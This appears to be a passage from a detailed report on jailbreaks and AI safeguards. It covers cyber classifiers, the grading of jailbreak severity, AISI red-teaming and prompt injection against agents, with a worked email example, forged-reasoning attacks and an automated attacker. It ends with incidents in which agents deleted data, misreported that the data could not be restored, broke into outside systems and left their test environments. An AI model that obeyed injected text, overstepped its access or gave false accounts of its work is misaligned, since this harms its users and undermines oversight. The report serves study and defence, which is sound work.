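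The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't predict how the classifier will perform against a new one. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. By Anthropic's account, ordinary programmers lost some useful help so that Fable 5 would stop producing output that weaker models already provided. To reduce the loss, Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. OpenAI similarly lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

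### When the forbidden and the useful are the same act

A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and can test the repair with a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. An attacker also needs to find the flaw and learn how to exploit it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a more detailed account of the model's policy, with four categories of cybersecurity request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
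|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow |

A legitimate request and a harmful one often differ only in who is asking and whether they are authorized. Suppose 100 people send a model the same request to search a program for flaws, and one of them is an attacker. However accurate it is, a classifier that reads only the text must either block the 99 defenders' requests or allow the attacker's.

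Developers can better decide which requests to allow if they know who is asking. OpenAI verifies the identity of security researchers and gives them access to more of its models' defensive capabilities, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. These researchers must also turn on extra account protection, because a criminal who stole an account could use its access. Such checks take preparation, as Anthropic found when the government's order suddenly made nationality matter.

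Anthropic also wants Fable 5 to find ordinary vulnerabilities but not those that other widely available models would miss. But a request to examine a program doesn't show which kind the program contains, and which vulnerabilities count as ordinary changes whenever another company releases a better model.

No classifier can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones exactly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless. It calls these a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may unblock requests within the margin without unblocking the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor.

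The margin makes bypasses harder to interpret. A researcher who gets a model to do something it normally refuses has defeated a safeguard, but the answer may only be one that Anthropic would have liked the model to give. Anthropic essentially argued this in its reply to the government, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the bypass was.

### Grading a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed grading cyber jailbreaks on four criteria: capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The Frontier Model Forum's later draft scale uses much the same four.

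In Anthropic's draft, the sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. A jailbreak that offers no capability gain receives CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may never lower it.

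A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software. The scenario assumes that no other tool could find it in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today.

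Tom's Hardware describes the Frontier Model Forum's proposal as strikingly similar to Anthropic's. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood, then combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation. A developer should still deal with a problem that scores zero, using its usual policies and security ratings. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

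If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are right, it would score zero for capability gain on either scale. With a common scale, the government and the company could have investigated the same question, but they would still have had to agree on who runs the comparison and how far to explore what a technique can do.

The existing tools used for comparison include AI models with weaker safeguards, so a jailbreak of a well-protected model scores low if a poorly protected one already offers the same help. This reasonably measures the danger that one jailbreak adds. But as poorly protected models become more capable, the same jailbreaks will receive lower ratings even though attackers can do more.

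## Expert red-teaming by government institutes

Government institutes don't sell models, and they employ specialists who can judge how serious a bypass is. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has evaluated advanced models since November 2023. Some of AISI's staff pose as attackers to try to obtain disallowed outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early test of four models. Basic jailbreaks obtained harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers repeated each attack five times. AISI still breaks the best-defended models, although this has since become much harder.

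### How the testers work

AISI mainly looks for universal jailbreaks, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) describes such a jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model over many exchanges, not just a single toxic reply.

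Serious misuse takes many exchanges. OpenAI assumes that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of them to get meaningful help with a cyberattack. Suppose each exchange needs its own trick, each trick works 90% of the time, and a single block ends the attempt. The chance of getting through 100 exchanges is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. An attacker with a universal jailbreak needs to find only one trick, because it can be reused in every exchange.

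The developer's policy can determine which requests count as malicious. When AISI began testing the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 against biological misuse, it used the definition of misuse in OpenAI's policies. Such a test measures how well the safeguards enforce the policy, but not whether the policy permits something dangerous.

Developers also give AISI information that ordinary users don't have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers could read the policy wording, the classifiers' verdicts and the reasoning of the model that reviews suspicious conversations. To see how this can help, suppose a prompt has to get past three layers, and one of ten changes to the wording will beat each layer. A tester who learns which layer blocked the prompt can beat them one at a time in at most 30 attempts, while someone who sees only a refusal may have to try all 1,000 combinations. OpenAI grants this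 access to help trusted testers find weaknesses that the company can then fix.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But some models took far more work to break than others. AISI compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model, because the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours for the second, which required a new attack.

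The effort rose about fortyfold, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures. The 10-minute figure is also the time it takes to apply a known attack. Blocking public attacks forces attackers to develop new ones, which accounts for at least part of the difference.

Expert time is also hard to compare across years. Davies, who calls it a rough metric, says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might have taken the same team longer a year earlier, and might take it less time a year later. He thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

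AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that its comparison of the two models measured how often they complied with harmful requests. A compliant answer may still be wrong, or too hard for a novice to use.

### Why the times differ so much

Even among recent models, some took Davies's team about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others from different developers took about five hours. The category of request made an even larger difference. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies thinks such differences help explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. If a developer concentrates its defences on a few dangerous subjects, its model can look robust in the safety report, and users can still post toxic outputs from it within days.

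AISI attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and which of its products get the most advanced defences. It hasn't found strong evidence that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. Capability can even help the attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

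The categories differ partly because developers build some safeguards for a single purpose. A classifier trained to detect biological misuse may not detect fraud. AISI also suggests that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because strict blocking inconveniences fewer people. Strict blocking is harder in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Protection can also be uneven within a category, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests even without a jailbreak.

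### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and later models

In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse of GPT-5.5. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

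GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. AISI attacked them in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, even though OpenAI improved the system in response to the findings each time. Some jailbreaks let the model carry out long agentic tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without appearing to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive skill. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

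Repeated rounds are more informative than a single test because they also test the repairs. AISI found more jailbreaks after the repairs. These may have been harder to find, but OpenAI's safety report doesn't include the length of each round.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from OpenAI and testers it engaged. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much of its ability to write exploits the jailbroken model kept. OpenAI's own searchers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. They had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, whereas the private testers were told which stage had blocked a request. OpenAI introduced countermeasures and is still testing them.

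Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of attack prompts in a test without classifiers. Sol refused 59.0% of the prompts on cyber misuse, and Astra refused 91.5%. On the severe biological prompts, Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. The test probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attack programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one program's attacks.

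The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how the safeguards handled ordinary requests in biology. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

The safeguards section of OpenAI's report on Astra doesn't mention a jailbreak test by AISI. AISI's list of red-team publications, which runs to late November 2026, includes a study of Astra's unsanctioned actions in simulations, but no jailbreak test of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. AISI may still have run such tests, because its results sometimes appear in a developer's safety report, as they did for Sol.

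### Why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found them in every round. The two tests were very different.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Combinations of known techniques, fixed in advance | Jailbreaks that experts developed against Sol's safeguards |
| Feedback used during an attack | None | The monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts |
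| Effort | 1,500 combinations, most of them tried on only a few requests | Several rounds, often with hours of work per jailbreak |
| Domain | Five domains, including cyber | Cyber, in the results OpenAI reports |
| Meaning of "universal" | Success on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain | Success across a range of malicious requests |

The results don't contradict each other, because a failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. AISI's main advantage was probably that its experts could observe how the safeguards responded and adapt their attacks. OpenAI had also fixed the reported weaknesses before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards than AISI did in its first rounds.

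The difference in definitions probably matters less. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests would fail FAR.AI's test but might meet AISI's definition. However, some of AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long agentic tasks, which is harder than getting a single answer.

FAR.AI didn't use adaptive programs, so its results don't show that only people can break Sol. The automated attack that AISI reported in February 2026 generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

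FAR.AI's result is most relevant to an attacker who relies on known tricks, while AISI's is most relevant to a skilled team with inside information. A capable criminal group would have the skill but not the information, and neither test measured how long such a group would need.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol on computers it controls, so it can block a newly reported jailbreak for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because other people hold copies. According to AISI, basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that safety training produced, and whoever runs the model can also switch off any classifier that came with it. Once one person has removed the refusals and shared the altered copy, others can download and use it without any skill at attacking models.

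AISI broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, by a factor of 15 according to a summary of Davies's talk. But it broke some poorly defended closed models about as quickly as open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model can at least strengthen its protection later, but gives up some of this control by letting customers train the model further or offering a version without certain safeguards.

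Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. If this works, the model never learns it, so a jailbreak cannot extract it. In 2025, AISI saw early evidence that this could prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. In October 2026, AISI reported a test on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological models rather than chatbots. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training. Someone who has the missing material may be able to teach it to the model.

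### Safeguards as a way to buy time

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy, but it doesn't claim that safeguards can prevent all misuse. According to AISI, better algorithms and more efficient computing keep reducing the cost of building a model with a given ability, so more developers can build such models over time and it becomes very hard to ensure that all of them add safeguards. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. During this time, people can put the ability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules and society can prepare.

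The benefit is clearest in cybersecurity. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the maintainers can fix it, and an attacker who later gets a similar model cannot exploit that flaw on updated computers. OpenAI similarly argues for giving defenders broad access to GPT-5.6, which it considers better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It warns that defenders' opportunity may narrow as models get better at attacking.

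Open-weight models limit how long the delay can last. AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly on cyber tasks to leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the newer gap persists, an ability that first appears in a well-guarded model in January will be available in an open-weight model between May and August. That may be enough time to repair much widely used software, but it is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

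The delay is also shorter for skilled attackers. A group as good as AISI's experts might break a closed model within days, although it would lack their inside information and could lose its accounts while experimenting. If the group then published a universal jailbreak, novices could use it until the developer blocked it. AISI's argument is more convincing when applied to people who can only copy published attacks, since FAR.AI's results suggest that the best safeguards already stop many of these attacks.

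## Agents that read text written by strangers

When AISI's experts attack a chatbot, they take the role of its user. But an agent also reads emails, web pages and files, and anyone who writes one of these can attack the agent by prompt injection without having an account. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that a single instruction planted in a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. The danger is greatest when the agent can both see private data and act for its user.

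### From an email to a tool call

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated test. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model can't open a mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the text of the emails to the model's input.

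One email concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the injection works, the model's next output is another tool call that marks the deadline email as read. The software carries out this call because it has the same form as one the user might have wanted. The model then writes a summary that doesn't mention the deadline.

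The user sees only the summary, so has no reason to suspect anything. The extra call would appear in the agent's log, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively. The same steps would work with a tool that sends files or money.

### One stream of tokens

Whoever wrote the marketing email has no authority over the assistant. But the model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and the email as a single sequence of tokens. The software marks the source of each passage with special tokens called role tags, usually with separate tags for the deployer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls, and the model's own reasoning and answers. The model has to learn in training to treat text with a tool tag as information rather than instructions, because nothing in the calculation of the next token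 forces it to.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer the source of a passage mainly from how it sounds. They tested this with forged reasoning, which is text that imitates a model's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is acceptable. In a chat test with 313 harmful requests, the attack success rate for six OpenAI models from 2025 was at most 4% with the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. Adding forged reasoning raised it to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three.

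The researchers then had another model rewrite the forged passages. The rewrites kept the argument but lost the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

These chat tests count as jailbreaks under the definitions used here because the user supplied the forged text. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness in agents when they asked one to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injection succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

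To find out how models process such text, Ye and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained the probes to estimate

P(role | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the model's internal activity at token t. The passages were identical, so the probes could learn only from the differences the tags made. But when the researchers put text from real users inside tool tags, the average probability the probes assigned to it being user text was 76% to 88%.

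The probes' estimates also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a secret file, using the same command each time but changing the text around it. The success rate was 2% where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text and 70% where it gave the highest.

The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style matters, because the argument stayed the same. The evidence about internal activity is weaker, because some other feature of the wording might both raise the probe's estimate and make the attack work. The probed models were also fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may separate the roles better.

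### Ranking instructions by their source

The main remedy inside the model is training it to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of text. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024. The deployer's standing instructions outrank the user's, and the model may use text from tools as information but never as instructions. Training rewards the model for following higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked text contradicts them.

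Such training could teach a model to track where text came from, so that it ignores a command in a web page however the attacker worded it. The model could instead learn what common attacks look like, and it would then miss unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly do the latter. They add that relying on what attacks look like makes a model less useful. If it treats every request to upload a file as suspicious, it will sometimes refuse its own user.

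OpenAI tests its models on known injections, which it places in the results of tool calls. One set targets connectors, which link a model to outside services. A harder set targets web search and function calling. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
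| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The improvement is large and came within a few releases. But because OpenAI already knew these attacks, the scores don't show whether the model tracks the source of text or only recognises familiar tricks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences showed that a defence can stop known attacks and still fail badly against attacks designed to beat it.

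### Competitions with new attacks

Public competitions test agents against people who invent attacks as they go. Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025, with AISI as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. Participants got every model to produce every kind of violation they were asked to cause.

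Instructions hidden in third-party material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. (Both figures probably exceed 3.4% because a session can include several attempts.) For forbidden actions, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The comparison isn't controlled, because participants chose their own methods and not every kind of violation had results for both types of attack.

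The organisers kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. A single attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too.

AISI used data from this competition to check whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with its robustness to the collected attacks. In a linear fit, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of o3-mini and o4-mini, which were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness.

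With so few models, an R² this low doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, but it is good reason for deployers not to assume that a more capable model will be safer.

Dziemian and colleagues, who work at Gray Swan, AISI, several AI companies and the US government's AI testing centre, report on a later competition devoted to injections in third-party material. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent perform a harmful action and give a final answer that showed no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

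In 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

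Participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider their results an upper bound on agents' single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Their test excluded multi-turn attacks, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

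### An attacker trained by self-play

Competitions are slow and expensive, so OpenAI built an automated attacker, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026). The model learned to attack through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents train against each other. It controlled one part of a scenario, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and earned a reward when its injection worked. The defending models earned a reward for resisting the injection and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

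OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, whose scenarios it hadn't trained on. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in effort. Anthropic has claimed the opposite, that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, and people also beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' tests. GPT-Red may be a much stronger program than those earlier systems. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

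GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. An attacker who practises elsewhere leaves no failed attempts for the real operator to notice when monitoring the agent.

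OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The finished Sol model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user. That figure doesn't measure resistance to text hidden in emails or web pages, and it comes from the same attacker used in training.

One result bears directly on Ye and colleagues' argument. An early version of GPT-Red discovered forged-reasoning attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, although participants in the 2025 competition had already used forged reasoning. The drop shows that training can greatly weaken a known kind of attack. It doesn't show whether Sol now distinguishes its own reasoning from text that resembles it or has only learned to reject a familiar pattern. Role probes could help settle this, but they require access to Sol's internal activity.

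OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in improper refusals. If that holds outside its own tests, the loss of usefulness that Ye and colleagues predict has been small so far.

### What the scores depend on

GPT-5.6 Sol looked less resistant when tested with other people's attacks. For its July 2026 report, Anthropic ran a benchmark of 1,130 injections from a later round of Gray Swan's competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The training that made Sol resistant to GPT-Red apparently did little against these attacks.

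Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rates in the same test. Attacks succeeded against it less often within 15 attempts (2.0%) than against Sol in one (3.1%). Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, ran the comparison, but it used attacks that Gray Swan had collected. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra did worse than Sol, at 30.4% within 15 attempts, although it had scored better than Sol on OpenAI's tests of known attacks against search and function calling.

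Anthropic also tested Claude against attackers that refine their injections over many attempts. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. The added safeguards include probes that look for injected instructions in tool results. In the browser test, a classifier also checked the agent's own tool calls and could block dangerous ones.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
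|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeed at almost the same rate, but the risks differ. In coding, an attacker with 200 attempts broke about a third of the scenarios. In computer use, every success came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The computer-use average of 0.54% would greatly understate the risk for an operator whose product resembled that scenario.

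The perfect browser result is largely due to the safeguards around the model. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether the professional red-teamers who wrote these attacks had tuned them to the safeguards. In the coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models, so it hadn't learned from Opus 5's responses. Attacks that aren't adapted to their target are easier to defend against. But the attackers could practise on the test scenarios themselves, while a criminal usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with each attempt.

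### Whether the problem can be solved

Some security specialists hope that programmers will learn to prevent prompt injection as they learned to prevent SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website inserts whatever a customer types as a name into an SQL command. An attacker can type part of a command instead, and the database will execute it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never executes the name, whatever it contains.

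In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer instructions, or marking passages as data, adds a distinction that the model itself doesn't enforce. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

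He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises making attacks less likely to succeed and limiting the damage when they do. He warns buyers against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can always rephrase.

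Ye and colleagues agree about current models but leave more room for a solution. They attribute the weakness to how models represent where text comes from, and ask whether better design and training could keep the roles apart internally. If so, a model might ignore strangers' commands however they were worded. But this would still be learned behaviour, without the guarantee that a parameterised query provides. A stranger could also mislead the agent without giving a command, for example with an email falsely stating that a meeting has moved.

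OpenAI's position is close to the NCSC's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which OpenAI published the same month, describes how the company uses automated attacks to find weaknesses in its browser agent so that it can patch them before criminals exploit them.

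The better scores since then don't refute either statement, because even a very good test result isn't a guarantee. The scores still matter. An attack that succeeds within 15 attempts 2% of the time is far less useful to a criminal than one that succeeds 20% of the time, and David C asks developers for this kind of reduction.

Whether the remaining rate of successful injections is acceptable depends on how many agents read the text and what they can do. If a million agents read a page with an injection that works 0.2% of the time, about 2,000 of them will follow it. That may be tolerable if they can only produce a misleading summary, but not if each can empty a bank account. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears developers will ignore this, as they did with SQL injection, which they brought under control only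 after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

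## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions

Agents have deleted a customer's data and broken into other companies' computers without any attacker misleading them. In most published cases, the agent took the forbidden action while trying to finish a task set by its user or developer. Unlike most laboratory tests of disallowed output, these cases involve real systems and sometimes real damage.

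### What a case report can establish

One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and often shows which barrier should have prevented it. It can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar runs passed without trouble. Eighty incidents would mean a failure rate of one in 25 million if two billion runs could have failed this way, but one in 125 if only 10,000 could have.

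Companies also publish only some of their cases. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

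Other counts vary widely, presumably because people count different things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

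Published accounts of these incidents often omit details that outsiders need in order to learn from them. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents and found a median delay of 70 days between the agent's first action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

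People can also wrongly blame an agent. After technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

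The table lists six of the better-known cases. EchoLeak is a flaw that researchers demonstrated, and nobody has reported an attack that used it.

| Case | Connected system | What the agent did | Known harm | Barrier that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's live database | Deleted the data during a freeze on changes | Temporary loss of business records | A written instruction |
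| EchoLeak, disclosed June 2025 | Email and files in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Could send out private data after reading a hostile email | None known | Injection filter and limits on outgoing data |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australian government statistics portal | Entered without permission during a research task | Access to non-public statistics | Portal's access controls and OpenAI's monitoring |
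| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's servers | Broke in to look for test solutions | Exposure of some private data and credentials | Isolation from the internet and monitoring |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Systems of three organisations | Broke in during cyber exercises | Unauthorised access, and malicious code run on 15 systems | Isolation from the internet |
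| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | The internet | Left its test environment and used an outside chatbot | None reported | Isolation and automatic shutdown |

### Agents doing ordinary work

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software for its customers. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. The agent had the technical access to delete the database, so only the model's obedience to Lemkin's instruction protected it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

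Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents, had more elaborate safeguards. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, a way to make Copilot disclose private data by sending its user an email. The user didn't have to click on anything. EchoLeak is evidence that several safeguards in a commercial product could fail together. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

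In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August, and that its review found no access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The case shows that a harmless request can lead to a break-in, but it doesn't establish that the agents OpenAI sells would do the same.

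OpenAI's response added to the damage. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that its first notice went to a general email inbox because staff had treated the matter as a technical problem. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports that he apologised and said OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time. He said this allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another break-in within 48 hours.

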